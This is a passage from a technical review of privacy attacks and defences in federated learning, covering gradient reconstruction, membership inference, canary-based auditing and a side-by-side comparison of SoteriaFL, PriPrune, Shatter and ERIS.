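They reran the attack on clients who kept their batch statistics private and released only averages over all the training data. An attacker who used these averages in place of the batch statistics got poor images. An attacker who recomputed the statistics from the current guess at the images did better on 16 small CIFAR-10 photographs, but could not produce a recognisable reconstruction of one large ImageNet photograph. Clients gain this protection only if they also withhold their running averages, since a server can recover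 the exact statistics from these, as Valadi and colleagues showed.

An attacker can read the label of a single image from its gradient, but images in a batch may share a label. A random batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images contains about eight of the ten classes on average, and the methods available in 2021 could not tell how many images belonged to each. Reconstructions got worse when the attacker also had to search for the labels. Assuming that the attacker knows the labels now matters less because, according to Du and colleagues, later attackers can also count the images in each class.

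Huang, Gupta and colleagues then gave the attacker both advantages and tested several defences on a ResNet-18. A higher LPIPS means more privacy:

| Defence | Accuracy | LPIPS, one image | LPIPS, batch of 16 | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Smallest 90% withheld | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Smallest 99.9% withheld | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
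| MixUp, six images | 90.4% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| InstaHide, four images | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 90% withheld and MixUp, four images | 91.4% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 90% withheld and InstaHide, four images | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Batch size alone can change which defence ranks as more private. Pruning 90% of gradient entries and mixing six images with MixUp reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but MixUp was more private for single images and pruning for batches of 16 and 32. An undefended batch of 32 also scored higher on privacy than a single image protected by 90% pruning, so attacking larger batches could make a weak defence look strong.

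Pruning and input mixing affect different parts of the computation, so clients can combine them. With batches of 32, pruning and InstaHide together made the reconstructed images almost unrecognisable but lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. If the attacker did not have the normalisation statistics, InstaHide alone was enough, and it lowered accuracy by about three points.

All four of InstaHide's designers took part in this study, though they tested a weaker version that mixes only private images. They also assumed a strong attacker, who could observe 20 epochs of training and knew which images the client had mixed and with what weights. These assumptions may explain why MixUp scored worse than no defence in batches of 16. They estimated that recovering one image from a client with 5,000 images would take 0.25 GPU hours with pruning and 934 with InstaHide, but a better decoding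 attack could lower the InstaHide figure.

The accuracy column comes from models trained in batches of 128, while the privacy column comes from attacks on batches of 1, 16 and 32. The results also depend on the dataset and network. To stop the strongest attack, clients had to withhold about 99.9% of the gradient entries on CIFAR-10, but at least 99.99% on MNIST with a small network that had no batch normalisation.

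### Attacks in practical systems

The systematisation by Du and colleagues, published at USENIX Security in 2025, examined how well honest-but-curious servers can rebuild images under more realistic conditions. On a ResNet-18, the attacks worked well for batches of fewer than 30 images and resolutions below 64 × 64 pixels. Attacks that search a generator's output worked better than other attacks on larger images and batches.

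Du and colleagues also argue that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch must give the same gradient, so exact recovery is impossible. For a ResNet-18, this would take a batch of about 3,600 CIFAR-10 images. The attacks failed on far smaller batches, so the gradients may still have contained enough information to recover the images.

Measured privacy also depends on the stage of training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers in every one of 100 training rounds and found a serious risk only in the early rounds. With one of the networks, VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. A test on an untrained network therefore shows the client when it is most exposed, and a test on a trained one can miss the leak. The early rounds deserve more weight because later training cannot undo a leak.

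Small changes to the network greatly affected how well the attack worked. On a simple convolutional network, the attack rebuilt images almost perfectly, with an LPIPS of 0.004. Shrinking the filters to a single pixel raised this to 0.151, and removing the pooling layers lowered it to zero. On GoogLeNet, the attack did better with the gradient of one early block, which held 2.27% of the parameters, than with the whole gradient (LPIPS of 0.088 versus 0.205), probably because the smaller problem was easier to search. Designers who split updates among receivers therefore can't assume that an attack on the full gradient is the worst case.

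A similarity score doesn't show whether the attacker recovered anything private. When Du and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs of clocks, the results showed the clock's outline but not the time. In pictures with numbers or text, the attacks recovered the background but not the writing. For a photographed medical form, failing to recover the writing would prevent most of the harm, even if the attack recovered the layout perfectly.

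### When an image counts as unrecognisable

Du and colleagues also tested four simple measures that clients often apply to their updates: rounding the entries, withholding small ones, clipping and adding noise. They simulated 100 clients, one of which was the victim and trained on ten images in a single step. Rounding entries to 2 bits stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%, but clipping did not stop the attacks. They concluded that clients can easily defend themselves.

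Their criteria were generous to the defences. They accepted an accuracy loss of up to 30% and counted any reconstruction with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Even so, the ROG attack reached an LPIPS of 0.091, low enough to count as recognisable, against clients who withheld small gradient entries while training Swin, a newer image classifier, on CIFAR-100. They also don't describe adapting the attacks to each defence, which raised the PSNR by more than 20 dB in the pruning tests by Luo, Yau and Song.

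Yue and colleagues concluded from their ROG experiments that simple measures do not protect clients. Du and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lack of a practical federated setting in that study. Part of it probably comes from the threshold for a successful attack. Yue and colleagues counted an average LPIPS of about 0.2 as a success for the attacker, whereas Du and colleagues would count it as a failure. Huang, Gupta and colleagues describe reconstructions with an average LPIPS of 0.45 as visually similar to the originals. LPIPS depends on image resolution and on the trained network that compares the images, so a threshold from one study may mean nothing in another.

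Averages can hide the images that leak most. When Huang, Gupta and colleagues attacked undefended batches of 32, the best reconstruction had an LPIPS of 0.18, about the same as the average when they attacked one image at a time. Du and colleagues defend averages, arguing that images in a batch usually leak about equally. They counted an image as leaked if its LPIPS was below 0.1 and its PSNR above 18 dB. In batches of 20, only 4% of images leaked, but the attack rebuilt the most exposed image 47.5% of the time. With a generator and batches of 100, the average LPIPS was 0.132, above their threshold for a leak, but the most exposed image still leaked in 8.75% of cases.

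### Tuning, rounds and matched strength

The accuracy score depends on how well the researchers tuned each method. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reduced the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 for the two highest pruning rates. With the original rate, heavy pruning would probably have scored lower. Researchers who design a defence have less reason to tune a rival's method this carefully than their own.

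Researchers often train every method for the same number of rounds, which penalises slow methods. Du and colleagues note that noise slows training. Suppose FedAvg levels off at 90% accuracy after 100 rounds, while a noisy method reaches 60% by then and 85% after 400 rounds. With a cap of 100 rounds, the noisy method appears 30 points less accurate than FedAvg, but the final gap is five points. Training for longer with the same noise would weaken the privacy guarantee, so researchers have to choose the number of rounds and the noise together for each method.

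Each defence also has a strength setting, such as a pruning rate or noise level. At their recommended settings, one defence may look more private and less accurate than another only because its setting is stronger. Matching them on accuracy and then comparing privacy is fairer, as in the comparison of 90% pruning and MixUp above. Plotting privacy against accuracy at several strengths for each defence is better still, because one defence may be more private at low accuracy and another at high accuracy.

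### The worst-exposed records

For membership inference, averages are even more misleading. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe a deliberately bad defence that trains no model and only announces whether one particular person's record is in the training data. With 25,000 members, an attacker can identify one of them (0.004%) with certainty and has to guess about the rest. The attacker's average accuracy would be almost exactly 50%, and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate would also be very low, so the defence would look excellent on both measures even though that person has no privacy.

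Aerni and colleagues studied 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which trains shadow models with and without a given record and fits a normal distribution to each group's scores. The attacker then checks which distribution makes the target model's score more likely. For example, if scores average 4 for members and 1 for non-members, both with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 3 is about 4.5 times as likely for a member.

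At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of training images across the whole dataset. It detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images had wrong labels, were ambiguous, or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land.

Training thousands of models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 records, called canaries, that imitate the most exposed records. Each canary was in the training data of a random half of 64 models. This gave 16,000 tests on non-members, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Images with random wrong labels worked well as canaries for ordinary training. The 500 most exposed real images worked poorly as canaries, with a true-positive rate of 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

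They tested five defences designed for, or thought to provide, privacy without a guarantee. They adapted the attack and the canaries to each defence and compared the defences with carefully tuned versions of DP-SGD. The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Method | Accuracy | Standard attack, random records | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
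| HAMP (disguises the model's confidence) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps the training loss from falling too far) | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learns from models that never saw the record) | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| MoCo (learns image features without labels) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD (learns from synthetic images) | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for at least 88% accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
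| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for higher accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD had the lowest score of the five in the standard test and the second-highest with canaries. SELENA's first stage provably reveals nothing about a record if an attacker queries it with only that record. However, a mislabelled image can leak through a nearly identical image elsewhere in the training data. When every canary had such a near-duplicate, the attack found 99.7% of the canaries.

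None of the five designers' original evaluations included a version of DP-SGD with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues reached 88% and 91% by adding very little noise and using techniques from recent research, such as averaging each image's gradient over several altered copies and averaging the model's weights over time. The 88% version had an epsilon above 3,000 and the 91% version above 100 million, so neither had a useful privacy guarantee.

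This baseline may not carry over to federated learning, because noise this weak may barely hide a record in a single gradient. A federated test would have to attack the updates themselves, with each client adding its own noise.

### Auditing with planted records

Researchers can also use planted records to estimate epsilon. A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on epsilon, and an audit gives a lower one. Older audits usually train a model hundreds of times with and without a record and apply the bound on true positives in reverse, so that epsilon must be at least the logarithm of the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to do this with one model:

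1. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. The auditor trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores every canary, for example by the model's loss on it.
4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower limit on epsilon.

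With $\delta = 0$, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the limit on membership inference accuracy given earlier. Steinke and colleagues proved that an auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently right with this probability. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that epsilon is at least about 1.6.

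Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would only show that epsilon is at least about 3.5, so an audit with few guesses can't detect a large leak. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues showed that epsilon was at least 1.8, while the proven upper bound was 4. Either that bound was loose or the audit missed part of the leak. If an audit's lower bound exceeds the proven upper bound, there must be a mistake somewhere, such as a client not clipping its gradients.

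Auditors can score canaries using only the finished model or every intermediate step. *UniAud* (2025) warns that single-run audits of the finished model are much looser and can understate the risk. An auditor testing a federated defence should therefore use the updates, as the server would. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats an audit as sending bits through a noisy channel and works out when a single run can give a reliable result.

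Good canaries are hard to choose. If an auditor plants many pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and each picture becomes harder to detect. Random wrong labels avoid this because the model can't learn a rule that explains them. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) proposes a way to design canaries for single-run audits and measures the results as both a true-positive rate and a limit on epsilon.

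### Models that have learned nothing

A defence can get a perfect membership inference score by ruining the model. If a classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.30 on every record, so no loss threshold can separate members from non-members and the attack's accuracy is 50%. The same score would be an achievement for a model that matched FedAvg's accuracy.

Untrained models leak images most easily, so the first round would look the most dangerous in a reconstruction test but the safest in a membership test based on the loss. But an attacker who compares updates with the gradients of suspected records can also infer membership in the first round, however little the model has learned.

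A floor baseline helps to separate what the updates reveal from what the final model reveals. Researchers measure it by attacking only the final model, as if the clients had never sent any updates. Fenoglio and colleagues include an idealised minimum of this kind in their tests of ERIS. Suppose membership inference is 80% accurate against FedAvg and 65% accurate against the final model alone. A defence that reduces attack accuracy to 68% has removed 12 of the 15 points that hiding the updates could remove. A defence that reduces it to 55% has probably changed the model itself, so researchers should check whether the model still works.

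Attacks on the finished model also show when hiding updates is not enough. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, attackers found every canary from the finished model when it was undefended. Shuffling and splitting leave the final model unchanged, so they could not protect the canaries from anyone who has the model. However, these attackers were strong, with shadow models trained on almost the same data, and a federated model may memorise less.

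In most federated systems, participants see every version of the global model, as Bai and colleagues point out, so attackers can do better than this floor even if nobody can read the clients' updates. Attacking the whole series of global models gives a more realistic floor for these systems.

### Checks for a fair test

A reader can check a comparison of defences for the following:

- The researchers state what the attacker knows, including labels, normalisation statistics and the defence's settings, and show how the results change without the less realistic assumptions.
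- They adapt the attack to each defence and confirm that it works on undefended clients.
- They attack the first round as well as later ones, using the batch sizes, local steps and network for which they report accuracy.
- They tune FedAvg, the noise baseline and every rival as carefully as the new method, and let each train for a suitable number of rounds.
- They compare defences at equal accuracy, or over a range of strengths.
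- They report the most exposed records, using canaries for membership inference and the best reconstructions for images.
- They include a blind guess, an attack on random numbers and an attack on the final model alone.
- They repeat the experiment with different random seeds and on more than one kind of data, so that readers can tell a real difference from chance.

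## SoteriaFL, PriPrune and Shatter tested side by side

The papers that introduced SoteriaFL, PriPrune and Shatter tested them on different models and data. PriPrune and Shatter were tested against different attacks and SoteriaFL against none, so these results do not show which method is best. Chu and colleagues compared PriPrune with other pruning methods, and Biswas and colleagues compared Shatter with Muffliato, which adds noise to the models that clients exchange without a server. Fenoglio and colleagues ran all three methods on the same tasks against the same membership inference attack. They were also testing their own system, ERIS, so they had an interest in the outcome, and they chose the settings for the other methods.

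### Tasks, rounds and attack

The comparison covers four tasks. LeNet-5 (62,000 parameters) was trained on MNIST images and ResNet-9 (1.65 million) on CIFAR-10 images, both from random weights. Two language models, DistilBERT (67 million) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), started from pre-trained weights. DistilBERT learned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and GPT-Neo learned to summarise CNN/DailyMail news articles. Each image task had 50 clients, the review task had 25 and the news task had 10.

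Each client held between 4 and 128 training records, or between 16 and 128 for the news data. Fenoglio and colleagues kept the datasets small because models memorise more when trained on few records, which makes membership inference most likely to succeed. The small datasets also lowered accuracy. FedAvg averaged 34.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with over 90% in tests that used the whole dataset.

Clients took one training step per round, except with GPT-Neo, where they made two passes over their data. Every method stopped after the number of rounds FedAvg needed to reach its lowest validation loss, which was 2 to 4 for the news, 14 to 22 for the reviews, 80 to 140 for CIFAR-10 and 120 to 250 for MNIST. This limit disadvantages any method that learns more slowly than FedAvg.

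The attack follows the single-run audit by Steinke and colleagues. Half of each client's data served as canaries, and a random half of these went into the training set. In every round, the attacker ranked a client's canaries by the model's confidence in them or by how well their gradients matched the update. For the top and bottom thirds only, it guessed whether they had been in the training set. The reported score is the highest accuracy in any round, averaged over all clients.

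Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then MIA accuracy, both in percent and averaged over the dataset sizes. For the news data, the first figure is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The floor is the accuracy of the attack on the final model alone.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | IMDB | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 34.9 / 68.5 | 88.9 / 65.1 | 79.6 / 68.2 | 33.2 / 97.9 |
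| Noise without compression, epsilon 10 | 19.0 / 63.4 | 61.0 / 57.2 | 54.0 / 50.6 | 26.0 / 52.0 |
| SoteriaFL, epsilon 10 | 17.2 / 58.8 | 57.3 / 57.1 | 54.2 / 51.3 | 25.4 / 52.1 |
| PriPrune, lowest rate (1% for images, 10% for text) | 26.3 / 65.7 | 77.4 / 62.2 | 74.2 / 66.4 | 30.8 / 89.4 |
| PriPrune, highest rate (10% for images, 30% for text) | 10.0 / 54.9 | 17.8 / 52.0 | 60.3 / 60.5 | 24.7 / 71.4 |
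| Shatter | 12.4 / 63.0 | 15.9 / 56.2 | 76.9 / 57.4 | 32.0 / 70.7 |
| ERIS | 34.8 / 63.0 | 88.9 / 56.1 | 79.3 / 57.4 | 33.2 / 70.6 |
| ERIS with shifted compression | 34.7 / 60.5 | 89.0 / 56.0 | 79.1 / 56.3 | 32.8 / 69.6 |
| Floor | 34.9 / 58.9 | 88.9 / 55.2 | 79.7 / 55.6 | 33.2 / 60.5 |

On CIFAR-10, hiding the updates completely could lower the accuracy of membership inference attacks (MIA) by 9.6 points compared with FedAvg. ERIS lowered it by 5.4 points, or 8.0 with compression, with almost no loss of model accuracy. SoteriaFL achieved the full 9.6-point reduction but halved model accuracy. PriPrune at its lowest pruning rate lowered MIA accuracy by 2.8 points and model accuracy by 8.6 points.

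These methods protect against different attackers. The ERIS score assumes an attacker who controls one aggregator and sees 2% of each update on CIFAR-10. SoteriaFL's guarantee holds even if the server and every other client work together.

### SoteriaFL with few records

The standard deviation of SoteriaFL's noise is proportional to 1/m, so a client with 4 records has to add 32 times as much as a client with 128. The averages hide this. On CIFAR-10, the results for different numbers of records per client were:

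| Method | 4 records | 16 records | 64 records | 128 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 27.1 / 84.8 | 34.4 / 70.2 | 38.5 / 59.3 | 38.9 / 56.1 |
| SoteriaFL, epsilon 10 | 10.0 / 69.9 | 10.9 / 58.3 | 26.0 / 52.9 | 26.5 / 52.1 |
| PriPrune, 10% withheld | 10.0 / 64.3 | 10.0 / 52.6 | 10.0 / 51.1 | 10.0 / 50.5 |
| Shatter | 11.5 / 78.0 | 12.4 / 64.2 | 13.0 / 54.7 | 13.6 / 52.0 |
| ERIS | 27.1 / 77.9 | 34.3 / 64.2 | 38.6 / 54.6 | 39.0 / 52.0 |
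| Floor | 27.1 / 70.3 | 34.6 / 56.9 | 38.6 / 53.1 | 38.9 / 51.7 |

With up to 16 records, SoteriaFL's model did hardly better than guessing among the ten classes. On MNIST its accuracy rose sooner, reaching 67.0% with 16 records and 79.5% with 128, compared with 89.2% and 93.1% for FedAvg. LeNet-5 has about a twenty-seventh as many parameters as ResNet-9, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The error bound that Fenoglio and colleagues derive for ERIS includes neither the number of parameters nor epsilon, because ERIS adds no noise.

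An epsilon of 10 gives no useful guarantee against membership inference, so SoteriaFL's low attack scores are evidence only about this attack. At an epsilon of 1, where the guarantee starts to be meaningful, SoteriaFL reached 12.2% on CIFAR-10 and 68.8% on MNIST, even with 128 records per client.

Almost all of SoteriaFL's accuracy loss comes from the noise. Clients that added the same kind of noise without compressing scored at most four points higher than SoteriaFL on any task. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, SoteriaFL without noise was slightly more accurate than FedAvg (36.0% compared with 34.4% for 16 records). MIA accuracy against it was also slightly higher (72.7% compared with 70.2%), so sending only 5% of the entries gave no protection by itself.

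On the film reviews, SoteriaFL's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% at every dataset size, just above the 50% that guessing would give. Raising epsilon to 100 should cut the noise tenfold, but accuracy rose by about one point at most. Clipping or the cap of 14 to 22 rounds may therefore also have limited accuracy. On the news articles, SoteriaFL's ROUGE-1 was about 25 or 26 however many the clients had, which is probably close to GPT-Neo's score before fine-tuning. Its MIA accuracy there was low mostly because the model learned nothing from the clients.

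### PriPrune at fixed rates

PriPrune withholds the weights with the largest gradients, which also matter most for the next step of training. On the image tasks, withholding 5% of them reduced accuracy to 11.2% on CIFAR-10 and 27.4% on MNIST. Chu and colleagues withheld far more without losing accuracy compared with the same pruning method alone.

In PriPrune's original design, each client learns which weights to withhold and how many, and Chu and colleagues trained for 5,000 iterations. Fenoglio and colleagues instead set the pruning rate themselves and stopped after at most 250 rounds, usually with one step per round. When they let clients make two passes over their data per round, PriPrune did much better. At a 1% pruning rate, it reached 37.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.2% for FedAvg, and lowered MIA accuracy from 94.0% to 81.6%. On MNIST, it reached 91.1%, slightly above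 FedAvg's 90.0%, and lowered MIA accuracy from 68.7% to 57.8%.

The published PriPrune figures also contain two mistakes. For the news articles, the paper's summary table gives the results for a 30% rate in all three PriPrune rows. The 10% figures in the table of tasks are averages of the paper's detailed results, which show much better summaries and much weaker privacy.

The other mistake concerns CIFAR-10. For clients with 8 and 16 records, the detailed results list accuracies of 28.4% and 29.6% at a 1% rate. Another table in the same paper gives the same figures for a 0.1% rate, and only 15.2% and 15.1% for 1%. If the second table is right, PriPrune's average of 26.3% and its MIA accuracy of 65.7% are both too high for a 1% rate.

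### Shatter on pre-trained and untrained models

Shatter stayed within three points of FedAvg on both language tasks but barely learned the image tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that Shatter raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points, but their baseline was decentralised training without a defence, in which clients average with only a few neighbours, as in Shatter. They did not compare Shatter with FedAvg, which averages over all clients in every round.

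Their set-up was also easier for Shatter. They trained 100 clients with an average of about 500 images each, made a full pass over the data in every round, and tuned the learning rate. Each virtual node had eight neighbours, whereas Fenoglio and colleagues used four. They also trained until the undefended decentralised system converged, instead of stopping when FedAvg converged.

The smaller number of neighbours probably matters little. In Shatter's convergence theorem, the number of neighbours r affects only the terms that fade as training continues, through a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 1/r) when there are many clients. This factor is 1.33 for four neighbours and 1.14 for eight.

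The round cap and the small datasets probably matter more, since a client that averages each parameter with about four others draws on far fewer records per step than FedAvg does. Even with local training increased to two passes per round, Shatter reached only 13.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32.0% on MNIST, where its results varied greatly between runs.

Even so, the MNIST results look too poor to be caused by Shatter's design. FedAvg reached 80.7% after learning from 200 digits in total, 4 on each of 50 clients. A Shatter client with 128 digits of its own reached 21.3%, and it would probably have done much better if it had trained alone.

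Shatter may have failed on the image tasks because its clients started from different weights. Averaging two networks that began from different random weights usually produces a useless network. The language tasks would have avoided this problem because pre-trained models all begin from the same weights. All clients in the original system start from identical weights, but the description of the ERIS experiments does not specify whether the clients there did too.

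Shatter's privacy scores are also puzzling. Its MIA accuracy was within about 0.6 points of that of ERIS without compression on every task and at every dataset size, even though only ERIS had a working model on the image tasks. A loss-based attack should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. The highest score may have come from an early round, when the two systems' models were still similar, or from comparing gradients, which works even on an untrained model.

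Biswas and colleagues found that noise failed on untrained models as well. On CIFAR-10, the model learned well when Muffliato added little noise, but membership inference remained almost as successful. With medium noise, training broke down after about 45 rounds, and with high noise the model did not learn.

### Scores for very small clients

When a PriPrune model's predictions are no better than guessing, MIA accuracy is still 64.3% with 4 records per client, compared with 50.5% with 128. The higher score with 4 records is partly a real leak, because one record has a large influence on the average of four gradients, and probably partly chance, because the reported score comes from the attacker's best round.

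If the attacker makes 100 guesses, two about each of 50 clients, random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of 100 independent rounds would be right about 62% of the time. The effect should be smaller in real rounds, which are not independent because the canaries stay the same. The floor comes from a single attack on the final model, so it isn't raised in this way, and the gap between a defence and the floor may look too large when clients have few records.

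A defence can also score below the floor. When the reviews were spread unevenly over clients, MIA accuracy against ERIS with compression was 67.0%, compared with a floor of 68.9%. Every aggregator in ERIS receives the complete global model, so it could have run the floor attack and done better. The attack used on ERIS was therefore not the best one available to the aggregator.

### Uneven data, more local training and larger datasets

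In the tests with uneven data, each client's records came mostly from a few classes. The review task had 10 clients, and each image task had 25.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 29.8 / 63.5 | 84.8 / 60.2 | 68.0 / 72.3 |
| SoteriaFL, epsilon 10 | 14.5 / 59.1 | 51.8 / 57.6 | 53.8 / 52.7 |
| PriPrune, lowest rate | 21.3 / 59.7 | 74.8 / 58.5 | 57.0 / 70.5 |
| Shatter | 11.6 / 62.2 | 17.7 / 59.7 | 62.2 / 68.3 |
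| ERIS with shifted compression | 30.2 / 62.7 | 85.1 / 58.2 | 67.5 / 67.0 |
| Floor | 29.8 / 61.9 | 85.0 / 56.1 | 68.9 / 68.9 |

ERIS again matched FedAvg's accuracy, but its privacy advantage shrank to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. Even hiding the updates completely would have improved privacy by only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, so any differences between defences there were likely to be small.

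More local training made membership inference easier. When clients made two passes over their data per round instead of taking one step, the attack's accuracy against FedAvg on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.5% to 94.0%, presumably because each local model fitted its client's records more closely before the client sent anything. Extra local steps make reconstruction harder, so a test with many local steps can overstate protection against reconstruction while revealing the risk of membership inference. ERIS with compression lowered the membership inference accuracy from 94.0% to 74.8% and kept FedAvg's model accuracy.

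Fenoglio and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with more data per client, up to 415 images each. At that size, FedAvg reached 63.3% accuracy and 82.2% MIA accuracy, while ERIS with compression reached 62.9% and 68.4%. PriPrune nearly matched FedAvg's accuracy, at 63.1%, with an MIA accuracy of 75.8%. The results table does not state PriPrune's pruning rate, which must have been low. Noise without compression protected best, with an MIA accuracy of 54.0%, but reached only 36.3% accuracy.

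This test left out Shatter and SoteriaFL, though SoteriaFL should benefit more than most methods from extra records. With 415 images per client instead of four, its noise would be about a hundredth as strong.

The results for larger datasets disagree with the main results where the two overlap. With 64 images per client, FedAvg's MIA accuracy is 59.3% in the detailed results but 93.9% in the test of larger datasets. The floor model is also more accurate in the second test, at 46.4% compared with 38.6%. The most likely explanation is that clients in the second test made several local passes per round, since 93.9% is close to the average for that setting.

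### Adding noise to a split update

Clients can combine noise with splitting, and Fenoglio and colleagues tested this at several noise levels. They label the levels as epsilons, but the labels run backwards. The runs labelled 0.001 have the highest accuracy and those labelled 1.0 the lowest, so the labels are probably noise multipliers, and the true epsilons are unknown. For clients with 16 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy and MIA accuracy were:

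| Noise | FedAvg | SoteriaFL | ERIS with shifted compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 / 70.2 | 36.0 / 72.7 | 35.1 / 58.9 |
| Weakest | 30.9 / 69.5 | 33.5 / 64.4 | 31.0 / 55.5 |
| Medium | 25.0 / 64.2 | 25.6 / 61.0 | 25.0 / 54.6 |
| Strongest | 13.3 / 65.1 | 10.0 / 56.8 | 12.2 / 54.0 |

At the same noise level, ERIS was about as accurate as FedAvg but had much lower MIA accuracy, so splitting added protection beyond what the noise provided. SoteriaFL was the most accurate at the weakest noise level.

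For ERIS, the weakest noise lowered MIA accuracy by 3.4 points and model accuracy by about four points. Stronger noise lowered MIA accuracy by at most another 1.5 points and ruined the model. A client that only wants to stop this attack would have little reason to add more than the weakest noise, but a privacy guarantee would require more than most of these runs used, and SoteriaFL at an epsilon of 10 barely learned with 16 images.

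Fenoglio and colleagues report that ERIS gave most of the best trade-offs between accuracy and privacy in these tests. They left Shatter out because it had already failed to learn with 16 images.

### Reconstruction

The reconstruction tests do not cover SoteriaFL or Shatter. They compare ERIS, PriPrune, ordinary noise and several kinds of compression, using the gradient of a single image. ROG attacked CIFAR-10 images, and GGL attacked ImageNet photographs. A higher LPIPS means more privacy:

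| Defence | LPIPS with ROG | LPIPS with GGL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.666 |
| Smallest 90% withheld | 0.228 | 0.670 |
| Smallest 99% withheld | 0.456 | 0.679 |
| Clipping to 10, noise setting 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.676 |
| PriPrune, 0.001% withheld | 0.305 | 0.686 |
| PriPrune, 0.1% withheld | 0.506 | 0.688 |
| PriPrune, 10% withheld | 0.569 | 0.696 |
| ERIS, two aggregators | 0.458 | 0.665 |
| ERIS, 50 aggregators, 2% of entries kept | 0.569 | 0.690 |
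| Random numbers instead of a gradient | 0.572 | 0.812 |

Against GGL, every defence in the test had an LPIPS between 0.665 and 0.696, compared with 0.666 without any defence. Fenoglio and colleagues write that the strongest versions of ERIS substantially increase LPIPS under GGL, but it rose only from 0.666 to 0.690, and PriPrune at a 10% rate did slightly better.

The GGL column is weak evidence about any defence, because the attack worked badly even without one. Its undefended score of 0.666 is worse than the 0.631 that a random photograph of the right class scored in tests by Yue and colleagues, though the two scores may not be comparable. The limit of 300 search steps per attempt may have been too low.

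ROG distinguishes the defences more clearly, but it does not adapt to them. PriPrune raised the LPIPS from 0.193 to 0.305 by withholding 0.001% of the gradient. If the model was the ResNet-9 from the other CIFAR-10 tests, that is about 16 entries out of 1.65 million. An attacker who ignored those 16 positions would lose almost no information, so the higher score probably reflects how easily a few false zeros disrupt the attack. The same problem may have inflated the scores of ERIS and the pruning methods.

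Fenoglio and colleagues also did not use SoteriaFL's noise in these tests. Their noise settings, between 0.0001 and 0.01, were far too weak for a useful epsilon, so the results do not show how well SoteriaFL would resist reconstruction at the epsilon of 10 used in the accuracy tests.

### Upload sizes and round times

Fenoglio and colleagues also calculated how much data each client sends per round:

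| Method | CNN/DailyMail | IMDB | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5.2 GB | 268 MB | 6.6 MB | 248 KB |
| SoteriaFL | 260 MB | 13.4 MB | 330 KB | 12.4 KB |
| PriPrune, lowest rate | 4.68 GB | 241 MB | 6.53 MB | 246 KB |
| Shatter | 5.2 GB | 268 MB | 6.6 MB | 248 KB |
| ERIS | 4.68 GB | 257 MB | 6.47 MB | 243 KB |
| ERIS with shifted compression | 46.8 MB | 31 KB | 39 KB | 8 KB |

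ERIS uploads slightly less than FedAvg because each client is also an aggregator and keeps one shard. Shatter's figures cover only the step in which a client hands its shards to its own virtual nodes. With the later steps included, Shatter moves 36.4 GB per client per round for the news task, compared with 10.4 GB for FedAvg, and 4.5 times as much as FedAvg for the other three tasks. Under Biswas and colleagues' formula, 36.4 GB corresponds to three neighbours for each virtual node, but Fenoglio and colleagues state four.

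Compression reduces a client's total traffic per round much less than its upload, because clients still download a full model. For GPT-Neo, SoteriaFL cuts a client's upload by 95%, but total traffic falls only from 10.4 GB to 5.46 GB. ERIS with compression needs 4.73 GB.

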